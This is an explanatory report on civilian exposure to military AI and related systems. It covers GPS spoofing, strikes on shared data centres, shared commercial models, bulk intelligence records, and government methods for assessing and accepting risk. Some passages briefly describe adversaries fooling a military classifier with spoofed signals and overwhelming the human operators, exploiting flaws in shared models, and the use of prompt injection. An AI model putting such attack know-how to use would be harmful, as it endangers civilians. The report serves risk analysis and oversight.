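Drones and guided bombs often navigate by satellite, so armed forces try to interfere with the signals. Jamming drowns out the signals with noise, while spoofing sends imitations that make a receiver calculate the wrong position or time. Both can cause errors in a military system that combines a machine-learning model's detections with position data, even though they don't attack the model directly.

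The interference is hard to confine because the real signals are so faint. A GPS signal reaches the ground with a power of about 10⁻¹⁶ watts. For simple antennas with a clear line between them, a transmitter delivers

P_received = P × (λ / 4πd)²

where P is the transmitter's power, d is the distance and λ is the wavelength, about 0.19 metres for the main GPS signal. A 10-watt jammer 100 km away therefore delivers about 2 × 10⁻¹³ watts, which is more than 1,000 times as strong as the satellite. Receivers can tolerate a good deal of noise, and an aircraft's body blocks some of it, so a jammer that small would not necessarily affect an airliner so far away. But military jammers can be much more powerful. Hills and the curve of the Earth protect many receivers on the ground, whereas an airliner at 10,000 metres has a clear line to transmitters about 350 km away.

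The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, reported that cases of aircraft losing the GPS signal rose 220% between 2021 and 2024. OPSGROUP, an association of flight operations staff, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day that August. The maritime data firm Windward counted about 970 affected ships a day around the Gulf during the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025. These figures predate the 2026 war, so they probably understate the present problem in that region.

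Most flights and voyages affected by navigation interference end safely because crews have other ways to navigate. Aircraft have inertial systems that work out their position from their own movements, and ships have radar. When accidents do happen, it is hard to tell whether interference caused them. Two tankers, the Front Eagle and the Adalynn, collided near the Strait of Hormuz in June 2025 amid heavy interference, but the United Arab Emirates attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships.

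In December 2024, the crew of Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 reported losing GPS as they approached Grozny in Russia, where air defences were responding to Ukrainian drones. The plane was then damaged from outside and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Russia's president later said that Russian missiles had exploded near the plane. The missiles appear to have caused the fatal damage, so the crash is better evidence of the danger of flying near air defences than of the danger of jamming alone.

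Jamming often affects the civilians it is supposed to protect. In April 2024, when Israel was jamming GPS to defend against attack, phones in Tel Aviv showed their location as Beirut. A government may reasonably prefer a few weeks of GPS errors to a drone strike, but the jamming also puts airline passengers from other countries at some risk.

Spoofed positions could also enter the data that military models use. Ships broadcast their positions, and software can search those broadcasts for suspicious routes. If spoofing makes a cargo ship appear to stop at a naval base, a model may flag the ship, although neither the crew nor the jammer intended this. There is good evidence that ships broadcast false positions, but harm to a wrongly flagged ship is so far only a possibility.

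### A data centre with two kinds of customer

In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The strikes started fires and cut power. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) lists banking, payments, food delivery, transport and logistics among the civilian services that failed. *Dawn* cites a *Guardian* report that the strikes were perhaps the first documented case of a state deliberately attacking commercial data centres to weaken an enemy's military and intelligence capabilities.

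Iran also published a list of technology targets that included facilities of Microsoft, Google, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle. It argued that such facilities were legitimate targets because they were "functional extensions of adversarial power". This argument has some basis, since US forces use commercial AI and cloud services. But Buzatu points out that the public record does not show that the AWS sites Iran hit were used for any military work.

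The laws of war set a narrower test than Iran's phrase does. An object such as a data centre is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. An attacker must do everything feasible to verify this beforehand. If doubt remains about an object that normally serves civilians, the attacker must presume it is civilian. The attacker may not strike even a valid target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain.

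A data centre that processes target data during a war could meet the first part of that test. The second part is harder to satisfy, because cloud providers can move work from one site to another. Suppose a building runs military software and also stores a small bank's records. If the software is also running elsewhere but the bank has no other copy of its records, destroying the building may barely interrupt the targeting. The attacker would then gain very little militarily, while the bank's customers would lose access to their money.

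Outsiders can't easily tell whether a shared building is in military use, because providers hide what runs where, for good security reasons, and the location of the work can change with demand. Buzatu argues that it would be wrong either to ignore real military use because civilians share the building or to treat every shared building as military. An attacker without good intelligence about a particular site should therefore not attack it. This rule gives civilians strong protection only if attackers follow it.

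The harm also spreads beyond the services that fail first. Geairon's *Deciding under algorithms* says the worst effects of attacks on infrastructure in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan came from long disruptions, as when a power cut stopped water pumps and hospital equipment. Attackers have to consider such effects if they can foresee them. But they may not know who a data centre's customers are, so they can't tell whether an outage would delay restaurant orders or medicine. According to Dawn, damaged transformers and cooling equipment can take months to replace.

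Buzatu recommends that armed forces keep military work out of shared data centres, as South Korea does with its dedicated defence data centre, or, where they can't, separate it strictly from civilian systems. Separation in software may stop a civilian customer from reading military files, but it doesn't protect civilian services from a drone attack, because both customers' systems are still in the same building. Only physical separation would have protected civilian services from this kind of attack, but with it armed forces lose some of the speed and low price that attracted them to commercial clouds.

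According to Dawn, Tehran has signalled that the regional offices of AI companies are high-value targets, which puts their staff at risk as well as the buildings. Civilians lose their legal protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and lawyers disagree about whether writing or maintaining military software counts as direct participation.

Most of the people who lost services in March lived in the Gulf and had no say over where the US military ran its software. Americans would face a similar risk if an enemy could reach data centres in the United States. There is strong evidence that civilian services failed, but no one has yet proved that military use of the affected data centres put those services at risk.

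### The same model in a hospital and a headquarters

Armed forces used to commission much of their software, but they now often buy the same models that civilians use. Buzatu recounts that OpenAI dropped its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, Meta opened its Llama models to defence agencies in late 2024, and Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. A hospital summarising patient notes and a military unit selecting targets may therefore use the same commercial model, or closely related ones.

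Geairon describes AI tools that help power companies balance loads and predict how one failure will lead to others, and notes that military planners could use the same techniques to estimate the effects of bombing a substation. The two kinds of tool may share no code, so similar methods alone don't show that they share a flaw. The risk of a shared flaw is greatest where both rely on the same model or software library.

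Sharing a model may leave the average damage unchanged while making a disaster far more likely. If 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year, an average of one fails each year. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more hospitals fail in the same year is about one in 13 million. If all 100 depend on one model and a single flaw disables it everywhere, the average is still one hospital a year, but there is a 1% chance each year that all of them fail together.

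In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Hospitals postponed operations and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. The accident shows how far a fault in a shared component can spread, but it involved conventional software, and a flaw in a model might not spread in the same way. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within hours, whereas retraining a model would take much longer.

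Military use may also give enemies a reason to study models that criminals would have left alone. An intelligence service that practises on the commercial version of a Pentagon chatbot may learn attacks that work against a hospital's assistant built on the same model. But the hospital can benefit if the military's testers find a flaw and the supplier fixes it for every customer.

An attacker could plausibly use one flaw in a machine-learning model against both an armed force and a civilian service, but no such attack is publicly known. The evidence for this risk is much weaker than for jamming or bad target data. Unlike a mistaken airstrike, such an attack would mainly affect a government's own citizens and those of its allies, because they are the model suppliers' main customers.

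### Records on people nobody suspects

Intelligence agencies collect information about far more people than they intend to investigate. Under British law, some of these collections are known as bulk personal datasets, in which most of the people are not, and are unlikely to become, of interest to the agencies. They may include travel or financial records. Machine learning makes these datasets more useful because software can search them for patterns that analysts would not have time to look for.

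The records can leak. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had taken background-check files on 21.5 million people, and US officials blamed China. The files covered applicants for government jobs that required these checks, along with many of their spouses and partners. Nobody had trained a model on the files, and the intruders used ordinary hacking. Today a thief could do more with such files. Dawn describes how AI agents could combine personal data from many sources to profile every engineer at a company and identify those who might be vulnerable to blackmail, or to select people to kill. If an agency trained a model on such files, the model could also leak parts of them.

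Agencies can also mislabel people. In 2015, The Intercept published slides about a US National Security Agency program called SKYNET, which searched Pakistani phone records for people whose travel and calls resembled those of al-Qaeda couriers. One of the people it ranked highest was Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed al-Qaeda leaders. According to the slides, the false alarm rate was 0.008% when the program was set to find half the couriers. Even at that rate, the program would wrongly flag 4,400 of 55 million phone users, probably far more than the number of real couriers.

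The slides show that an agency used machine learning to rank people in this way, and that a journalist's ordinary work could look suspicious to it. But they don't show whether anybody acted on these labels, and the program is more than a decade old. There is also good evidence of leaks. Much less is known about how often people now lose a visa, a job or their freedom because of a false label, since agencies rarely tell people what their files contain.

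### Who could know of the risk or avoid it

People can sometimes protect themselves from a danger they know about, but secrecy usually keeps civilians from learning about the dangers these systems pose. The parents in Minab, for example, had no way to learn that an American database listed their children's school as a military site.

| Source of the risk | Who is most exposed | Could they know? | Could they avoid it? |
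|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target data or a wrong identification | Mostly foreign civilians in or near a war | Hardly ever before a strike or arrest | Only by leaving the area, if they can |
| Jamming and spoofing | Travellers and crews of any nationality, and residents near the jammer | Crews often notice, but passengers rarely do | Airlines and ships can sometimes change route, and passengers can only decline to travel |
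| Shared data centres | Customers and staff, mostly in the country that hosts the site | Rarely, because providers conceal where military work runs | A business can keep a backup elsewhere, but its customers depend on it to do so |
| Shared models and components | Patients, passengers and utility customers, mostly in the supplier's own country and its allies | They may learn which model a hospital uses, but seldom that it has a flaw | Hardly, unless another hospital or utility is available |
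| Intelligence records | The agency's own citizens, and foreigners whose data it collects | Usually only after a leak or a court case | Hardly, because everyday life creates many of the records |

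## How can a government measure the exposure of its civilians?

Civilians can rarely find out how much risk these systems pose to them, but a government can estimate it. It can count the people within a system's reach, measure how often the model makes ordinary mistakes, and test how often staff catch them. It can't measure how likely an enemy is to attack, and the usual methods treat attacks as random events. The government should therefore estimate exposure as a range and keep what it measured separate from what it guessed.

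### From a list of systems to an estimate

The standard American method comes from NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which was still current in March 2026. Assessors identify threats, vulnerabilities, the harm that could follow and its likelihood, then combine harm and likelihood into a level of risk.

To measure the exposure of its civilians, a government would first list its systems and the people each one could affect. The Pentagon's count of 378 uses of AI is a start, but the list also has to show which systems depend on the same model, database or data centre. Otherwise, assessors could mistake one shared flaw for many small, separate risks. NIST describes assessments of a single system, a mission and a whole organisation, and a flaw in a shared model may show up only when the whole organisation is assessed.

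The assessors then write scenarios, short accounts of how harm could happen. For example, an old label might lead to a missile strike on a building that has since become a school. For each scenario, they estimate how likely it is, how many people it would hurt and how badly, and they state how sure they are of these estimates.

NIST lets assessors start from the threats, the vulnerabilities or what could be harmed. The last is probably best for measuring civilian exposure. A team that started with schools near military sites would have had a reason to check for an outdated label like the one at Minab, which a team that started with enemy hackers might never have considered.

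Some of the likelihoods are easy to measure. Suppose an agency picks 300 labels at random from its target database, checks them against recent pictures and finds ten that are wrong. The error rate is about 3.3%, with a 95% confidence range of 1.6% to 6%. A list of 1,000 targets drawn from the same database would probably contain between 16 and 60 with wrong labels.

Attacks are harder because their likelihood has two parts. A summary of NIST's method by Rolling Thunder Security separates them:

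chance of a successful attack = chance that an enemy tries × chance that the attempt succeeds

A red team can help to estimate the second part, but not the first.

The guide does not apply to national security systems, a legal category that includes most military command and intelligence systems, although officials may choose to use it for them. NIST also warns that any assessment's validity is "bounded in time". The Pentagon plans to adopt new models so quickly that an assessment could be out of date within weeks.

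### Britain's reasonable worst cases

The UK government uses one method to assess the risk of every kind of national emergency, from floods to cyber attacks. It keeps the full National Security Risk Assessment secret and publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. The July 2026 edition covers 95 risks, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

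A department takes responsibility for each risk and describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version that is still plausible. Without this rule, officials might compare the best case for one risk with the worst case for another, according to internal guidance published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024).

The department then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within two years if it is a deliberate attack, or within five years if it is not. The government uses the shorter period for attacks because such threats can change much more quickly.

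| Likelihood score | Chance of happening at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Over 25% |

Officials also score impact from 1 to 5, considering seven kinds of harm, including deaths and injuries, loss of essential services, economic damage and damage to international relations. They plot both scores on a grid, with lines showing the uncertainty, and outside experts challenge the results. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) says officials also rate their confidence in each score, based on the quality of the evidence and the assumptions behind it.

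The grid makes very different dangers easy to compare, but it can mislead because it combines probabilities measured over different periods. A 5% chance over two years is about 2.5% a year, while a 5% chance over five years is about 1% a year. An attack assessed over two years may therefore be 2.5 times as likely in a given year as an accident assessed over five, even though both are in the same column. The difference may be larger still because each column covers a range of probabilities.

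Relying on a single worst case is also risky. Before 2023, the pandemic scenario in the UK government's risk register assumed a disease like influenza. After COVID-19, the government began using several scenarios to assess a risk's impact, according to the *National Risk Register 2025* (2025). The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which reviewed the method, also recommends using scenarios to explore uncertainty.

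The UK's National Risk Register covers some of the ways military systems can expose civilians. The 2025 edition includes the loss of satellite navigation and timing. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the 2026 edition adds cyber attacks on data infrastructure and a widespread IT failure like the CrowdStrike outage, and some of its new cyber scenarios could in theory cause mass casualties. On the 2026 grid, an accidental national disruption to data infrastructure scores 4 for both likelihood and impact. The likelihood score means a 5–25% chance over five years, or roughly 1–6% a year.

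The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers AI as one of 26 long-term problems, separately from the government's published risk register. Departments also have to show how AI could make sudden emergencies worse. The published register does not describe a scenario in which an enemy fools a British military model, but the government leaves some sensitive risks out of it, so the secret assessment may include one.

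The scores mainly count harm inside the UK, even when the event happens abroad, which is a larger gap for civilians. If British forces bombed a foreign school by mistake, the deaths would add little to the score, although the strike could still raise it by breaking international law or damaging the UK's foreign relations. To measure the risk from targeting errors, a government would have to count harm to people in other countries separately.

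### What 17 American assessments left out

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the US agencies that oversee critical infrastructure, such as water and energy, to assess the risks of AI in their sectors every year. The first assessments were due within 90 days, and the agencies submitted 17 to the Department of Homeland Security by January 2024. The Government Accountability Office published a review of them in December 2024.

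GAO checked whether each assessment had a documented method, listed the uses of AI, identified the risks, evaluated the level of each risk, identified ways to reduce the risks, and matched those measures to particular risks. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges DHS to Update AI Risk Assessment Guidance, Template* includes most of this list. All 17 assessments identified uses of AI, such as surveillance of facilities, but most did not fully identify the risks or how likely they were. None measured risk by both the size of the harm and its probability. As a result, none could fully match protective measures to risks.

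To tell which of two possible failures is worse, an agency needs to know both how many people each would harm and how likely each is. Suppose one failure would harm a million people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a year, while another would harm 1,000 people and has a 1 in 5 chance. The first harms 100 people a year on average and the second harms 200, so assessors who consider only the size of the harm would rank them in the wrong order.

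The short deadline contributed to these gaps, and so did DHS's guidance, which did not fully cover all six activities. DHS published safety guidelines for the owners of critical infrastructure in April 2024, as MeriTalk reported. In August it published a better template for the assessments, which still did not fully cover how to identify risks and their likelihood. DHS accepted GAO's recommendation to fix this, and officials planned to issue new guidance in November 2024, in time for the next assessments in January 2025.

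GAO's recommendation to DHS was still open in February 2026. President Trump had revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and a review of federal preparedness had paused work on a related presidential memorandum. DHS now expects to finish by 31 March 2027, more than two years after GAO asked it to act quickly.

The assessments covered only civilian infrastructure, so even complete ones would not have measured the risk from the armed forces' own systems. GAO was right to ask for likelihoods, but these are easier to estimate for accidents than for attacks. An agency can use past failures to estimate how often a pump controller will fail, but past attacks are a less reliable guide because an enemy may adapt to the agency's defenses.

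### Why an enemy's choice isn't a fixed probability

Many security assessments use the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

in which threat and vulnerability are probabilities (that someone attacks, and that the attack succeeds). Britain's method is similar. Officials weigh an attacker's intent and capability against the target's vulnerability, turn the result into one percentage, and plot it on the same grid as floods and storms.

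But an enemy who finds one target well defended may choose another, whereas stronger roofs in one town don't make a storm more likely to hit the next. Suppose an attack on either of two systems, A and B, has a 40% chance of success, and a successful attack would harm ten people. In the past, 90% of attacks were on A. The government can reduce the two success rates by a total of 30 percentage points.

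| Defence | Average harm per attack, by the formula | Average harm per attack, if the enemy picks the weaker system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 people | 4.0 people |
| All spent on A | 1.3 people | 4.0 people |
| Split equally | 2.5 people | 2.5 people |

The formula favours spending everything on A because it assumes that 90% of future attacks will be on A, whatever the government does. If an enemy switched to B, that spending would be useless.

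The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) criticised the formula in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, after examining a method that DHS used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. He objected, among other things, that the formula ignores links between threat, vulnerability and consequence, and that this can reverse its rankings.

Multiplying the average threat (the chance of an attack) by the average vulnerability (the chance that an attack would succeed) can rank systems in the wrong order when the two are linked. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an enemy has captured a drone. If it has, it will study the drone's model, attack and succeed. If it hasn't, it won't attack, and would fail if it did. Threat and vulnerability both average 50%, so multiplying them gives a 25% chance of a successful attack, but the true chance is 50%. For a second system,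 with a threat and a vulnerability of 60% each and no link between them, the true chance is 36%. An assessor who uses the formula would rank the second system as more dangerous, although it is safer.

Reasonable worst-case scenarios have the same problem. Officials leave out very unlikely combinations of events, such as two sensors failing in the same minute. That makes sense for accidents, but an enemy can cause both failures on purpose.

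The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), which Congress requested, was less critical of the formula's three parts. It called them a suitable framework for breaking risk down, but wrote risk as a function of the three rather than their product, which allows one part to depend on another. According to Security Today's *Report Reviews DHS Approach To Risk Analysis* (2010), the review found that the department's analysis of natural disasters was mature but its work on other threats needed substantial improvement. The Council advised the department to keep the framework while recognising how complex each part is for terrorism, and to make more use of social science. An earlier Council committee had found that the models in the department's 2006 bioterrorism assessment failed to treat terrorists as intelligent adversaries.

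The three parts are still useful as a checklist of what assessors need to know. Leaving out the threat, as the target-ranking method CARVER does, would overstate the risk from enemies who lack the means to attack. But multiplying three fixed numbers is a poor way to decide what to defend. Cox and the Council were writing about terrorism, but their objection probably applies at least as strongly to states, which have more resources to study a defence before choosing where to attack.

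### Ranges, costs and games

Cox's alternative is to model the enemy's decision. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes his description of two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence with those responses in mind. If the enemy wants to cause as much harm as possible, the defender looks for the defence d that gives

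min over d of [ max over a of V(a, d) × C(a) ]

where a is the target the enemy chooses, V is the chance that the attack succeeds against that defence, and C is the harm. In the example of systems A and B, the answer is to split the money equally.

Defenders of the older methods objected that small examples like this don't show that game models would work on problems as large as national terrorism. One small example is enough to show that the formula can produce bad advice, but the objection is a fair warning about using game models in practice. An analyst who builds one needs to know what the enemy wants and what it can see. An enemy who wants to discredit an air force might prefer to trick it into bombing a school, even if an attack on its radar would do more military damage. An enemy who can't tell which system is better protected may keep attacking A.

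Another option is to estimate the attacker's costs. An enemy who acts rationally will attack only if

chance of success × value of success > cost of the attack

If a campaign costs $5 million, has a 25% chance of success and would be worth $10 million to the enemy, its expected return is only $2.5 million, so a rational enemy won't try it. A defence that raises the cost can therefore prevent an attack even if it leaves the weakness in place. A red team can measure costs more easily than intentions, and DARPA's SABER programme includes cost in its score. But the value of success is still a guess, and some enemies will accept a loss.

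The simplest option is to give a range for anything that nobody can measure. An intelligence agency may be unable to say whether the yearly chance of an attack is 3% or 6%, but it might be fairly confident that it is between 1% and 20%. Assessors can then check whether their advice changes across that range. If a cheap safeguard is worthwhile even at 1%, they can recommend it without a more precise figure.

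Zhang and colleagues at RAND suggest four questions for assessing the threat to a particular military AI system: whether the enemy wants to interfere with the system or its mission, what it could plausibly do to change the outputs, what that would cost, and what the defender could do in response and at what cost. These questions fit Cox's criticism fairly well because they account for the enemy's aims and budget. Analysts still have to turn the answers into numbers before they can compare them with the risk of ordinary error.

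### An invented example: civil flights

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose a country's air-defence system uses a classifier to distinguish civil flights from hostile aircraft and missiles. It sorts 2,000 civil flights a day, or 730,000 a year, and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 as hostile, which makes 7.3 wrong flags a year. Operators catch 99% of these mistakes, so the number of wrongful engagements (cases in which the system fires on a civil flight) is

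730,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.01 = 0.073 a year

or one every 14 years or so.

A government can use RAND's questions to include an attack in its assessment. An enemy might want the country to shoot down an airliner, because that would discredit the country's government or force it to switch off its air defences. The enemy could try to make airliners look hostile by sending false position signals. It would need transmitters near the flight paths and some knowledge of the classifier. The country could compare each flight with its filed flight plan, but this would slow its response to real missiles.

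Suppose such a campaign raises the classifier's error rate to 1 in 100 for 350 flights, about four hours of traffic, before someone notices and stops it. That produces 3.5 wrong flags. The operators are overloaded and catch only 90% of them, so each campaign adds

350 × 1/100 × 0.10 = 0.35 wrongful engagements

One four-hour campaign is therefore as dangerous as nearly five years of ordinary operation. If the chance of a campaign in any year is between 1% and 20%, the yearly figures are:

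| Source of risk | Wrongful engagements a year |
|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 0.073 |
| Attack, if a campaign has a 1% yearly chance | 0.0035 |
| Attack, if a campaign has a 20% yearly chance | 0.07 |
| Total | 0.0765 to 0.143 |

The attack could add as little as 5% to the ordinary risk or nearly double it.

To express this as exposure, suppose each flight carries 150 people and every wrongful engagement kills everyone aboard. Ordinary error then causes an average of about 11 deaths a year, and the attack adds between 0.5 and 10.5 a year. Nobody would die in most years, because the deaths would come 150 at a time. Over ten years, ordinary error alone would have about a 52% chance of bringing down at least one airliner.

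The weakest assumption is that wrong flags would overload the crew, since a trained crew could probably handle three or four in four hours. The drop to 90% is more plausible if the enemy also sends drones or decoys, which would fill the operators' screens. Zhang and colleagues expect large numbers of false detections to overwhelm the people who review them, possibly until they have to ignore the AI system.

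### Which number matters most

The table shows which inputs matter by changing one at a time from a middle case. That case assumes a 5% yearly chance of a campaign, which gives a total of 0.073 + 0.05 × 0.35, or about 0.091 wrongful engagements a year. The table uses the full range for the chance of a campaign. For the other inputs, it halves and doubles the rate of error or the number of flights.

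| Input | Range tried | Total a year | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong flags that operators catch on ordinary days | 99.5% to 98% | 0.054 to 0.164 | Slip false flags into their normal work, with weapons disabled |
| Classifier's ordinary error rate | 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 50,000 | 0.054 to 0.164 | Run it on real traffic without connecting it to weapons |
| Yearly chance of a campaign | 1% to 20% | 0.077 to 0.143 | Nobody can measure it directly |
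| Classifier's error rate under attack | 1 in 200 to 1 in 50 | 0.082 to 0.108 | Red-team attacks |
| Flights affected before someone stops the attack | 175 to 700 | 0.082 to 0.108 | Timed drills |
| Share of wrong flags that operators catch under attack | 95% to 80% | 0.082 to 0.108 | Drills during a simulated raid |

The attack's share of the risk depends most on the chance of a campaign, because the highest plausible value for that chance is 20 times the lowest. But the total risk depends even more on how well the system works on ordinary days, so a government that only tries to predict attacks could miss a larger problem in its own operations. If operators catch 98% of wrong flags instead of 99%, that adds 0.073 wrongful engagements a year, slightly more than the attack adds at the top of its range.

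Measuring the ordinary error rate takes a long time. In a year of trial operation, the classifier would wrongly flag about seven flights. If it wrongly flagged exactly seven, the true yearly average could still be anywhere from about 3 to 14. That range is wide, but much narrower than the range for a campaign.

The operators' catch rate is harder to measure, because seven real mistakes a year are too few to learn from. The government would have to create false flags to test them. As with red-team tests, if operators caught all 300 false flags, the government could be 95% confident that they miss no more than about 1%. But operators who suspect a drill may be more careful than usual, so the testers would have to mix the false flags with real ones.

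The inputs also affect each other, as Cox warned. War makes a campaign more likely and leaves operators tired and busy. If a campaign has a 20% yearly chance and operators catch only 98% of wrong flags on ordinary days, the total is 0.216 a year, compared with 0.143 if only the chance of a campaign rises. Assessors should estimate peace and war separately, and test operators at their worst moments, such as the end of a night shift, because an enemy can choose when to attack.

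Measuring these inputs can also show how to reduce the risk. If staff could detect the attack within 30 minutes, it would affect about 42 flights instead of 350, and each campaign would add 0.042 wrongful engagements instead of 0.35. A shorter attack would also be less useful to the enemy, which might make a campaign less likely. The enemy might then look for another target, so the assessors would have to repeat the exercise for the country's other systems.

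Given the other numbers, the attack causes more wrongful engagements than ordinary error only if the yearly chance of a campaign is above 0.073 / 0.35, or about 21%. Intelligence officials may be able to judge whether the real chance is above that threshold even if they can't estimate it exactly. If drills showed that overloaded operators caught only half the wrong flags, the threshold would fall to about 4%, and that judgement would be much harder.

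## When is the exposure acceptable, and who decides?

In the invented air-defence example, ordinary errors would lead the system to fire on a civil flight about once every 14 years. Someone must decide whether to accept that risk and switch the system on. In the United States, the decision usually falls to an official of the organisation that wants the system, and the main American rules set no numerical limit on civilian deaths. Britain has numerical limits for dangerous industries, but this system would meet one and exceed another. The laws of war require care but also set no numerical limit.

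### One official for each system

The Pentagon uses its Risk Management Framework to decide whether a system's cybersecurity risk is acceptable. Staff judge how much harm a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would do, then choose safeguards to match, install them and have assessors check them. An authorising official reads the results and decides whether to accept the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Nobody may operate the system without that approval.

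Under DoD (2022), the Department of Defense instruction that governs the framework, every system must have an authorising official. This person must work for the government, know the technology involved and take a training course. Managing and reducing risk also counts in the official's annual performance review. If a system fails, one person should therefore be able to explain why it was in use.

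In September 2025 the Pentagon, under its new name, the Department of War, announced a new process with more automation and continuous monitoring. Officials called the framework "previous" and blamed its checklists and manual work for slowing delivery and leaving systems vulnerable (Department of War, 2025). But the official chart, DoD's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, keeps the old steps, including "Authorize", under new headings, so someone still has to accept the risk.

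In July 2025 the U.S. Army let corps commanders, who each lead tens of thousands of soldiers, appoint some of the authorising officials who decide whether a system is safe enough to use, according to the Army's *Authorizing Officials for Operational and Tactical Enclaves* (2025). A corps commander knows better than an office in Washington how going without a system affects operations. But the commander may also badly want the system that the appointed official has to judge.

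### What the approval covers

The Pentagon checks AI models more lightly than the systems they run on. Its AI security guide, DoD (2025), requires an authorisation for the computers and software around a model, but only an assessment of the model itself, recorded in the system's file. Adding a model to an approved system usually doesn't need a new authorisation, although the authorising official can require one. This helps the Pentagon adopt commercial models within 30 days of their release, but it also means a system's approval may be older than the model inside it.

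The guide is advisory, but every system must still be authorised. Each organisation sets its own risk tolerance, and the department acknowledges that there is no single standard for how much evidence is enough. An authorising official may accept the risk of not monitoring an AI system if they justify it in writing.

Authorising officials are also not responsible for how well a model performs. Test results should inform their decision, but other offices set the standards for performance. An official could therefore approve a targeting tool as secure without having to decide how often it can acceptably mistake a school for a barracks.

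Congress called for firmer rules in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025. The act requires the Pentagon to write a department-wide policy on AI security within 180 days, covering threats such as prompt injection, tampering and the theft of models. It also calls for security requirements for the AI that the Pentagon buys, and for a team to assess models. The deadline for the policy passed in June 2026. The Pentagon's online library still listed the 2025 guide in July, but that doesn't prove that the Pentagon missed the deadline, since a new policy could exist alongside the guide.

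The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which the Biden administration issued in October 2024, contains the rules that would have helped most in the cases described earlier. It barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff, and from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI without warning readers. Such a warning might have stopped the false report about the Chinese ship much earlier.

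It is unclear whether the 2024 framework is still binding. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that had led to it and told officials to review what agencies had done under that order. CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, lists the framework among its online resources, but that is weak evidence that anyone enforces it.

### A table that treats one death like 150

The Pentagon has a separate process for accidents, under the safety standard MIL-STD-882E. The original text is DoD's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2012), and the current edition, the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), adds one set of changes. That edition may not last, because in 2024 DeLuca described a working group that was considering whether to revise, replace or cancel the standard.

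Assessors rate the severity and probability of each hazard, then use a table to convert the two ratings into a risk level (U.S. Air Force, 2014). Slides from NDIA, a defence industry association, reproduce the table.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
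| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Higher risks need more senior approval. Under the Pentagon's acquisition rules, a programme manager can accept a low or medium risk, an executive above the manager can accept a serious one, and only the top acquisition official of a military service can accept a high one. Since 2007, someone has had to accept the risk before the Pentagon exposes people to it, according to the National Defense Industrial Association.

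The risk level can depend on what the assessors count. Suppose the air-defence system stays in service for 20 years. At 0.073 wrongful engagements a year, it would cause an average of 1.46 over its life, which gives a 77% chance of at least one. Under the standard's guidance, anything above 10% over an item's life is "frequent", so the risk is high. If the assessors instead used the chance per flight, which is 1 in 10 million, they could call the hazard "improbable", because that chance is below one in a million, and rate the risk as medium. The programme manager, whose job is to deliver the system, could then accept it.

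Older NDIA slides support the first way of counting, because the numbers in the previous edition applied to an individual item. The slides also show that the one-in-a-million threshold has little scientific basis. A committee chose it, and it came from work on munitions, where it had "seemed 'unapproachable'".

Another weakness of the table for measuring civilian exposure is that its highest severity category, "catastrophic", already includes an accident that kills one person. An error that brings down an airliner therefore gets the same severity as one that kills a mechanic. This scale made more sense for a standard whose foreword begins with protecting personnel from accidents.

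The two processes also divide the risk to passengers between safety officials, who assess accidents, and authorising officials, who assess attacks. In the air-defence example, they might separately accept 0.073 wrongful engagements a year from ordinary error and up to 0.07 from enemy attacks. It is unclear whether anyone would have to approve the total.

### Who approves AI in Britain

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, requires each use of AI to have an ethical risk rating, which determines who has to approve it. The part of the ministry that runs the project, such as the Army, handles minor and moderate risks. A major risk needs approval at the level of the whole ministry, for example from its investment committee. A critical risk goes to the second permanent secretary, a very senior civil servant, or in exceptional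 cases to ministers.

Version 1.1 of the policy dates from November 2024. The UK Ministry of Defence has promised to review the policy at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026. In a later report, the ministry described the policy as the principal policy framework for AI. It also described many of the requirements as an ideal to work towards, because it had not finished developing the tools to meet them.

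The British rules deal with civilians more directly than the American security guide does. Project teams must identify everyone a system could affect, including civilians and the targets of military action, and assess the effect on each group. If severe harm is occurring or there is a catastrophic risk, the ministry must safely halt the system until it can manage the problem.

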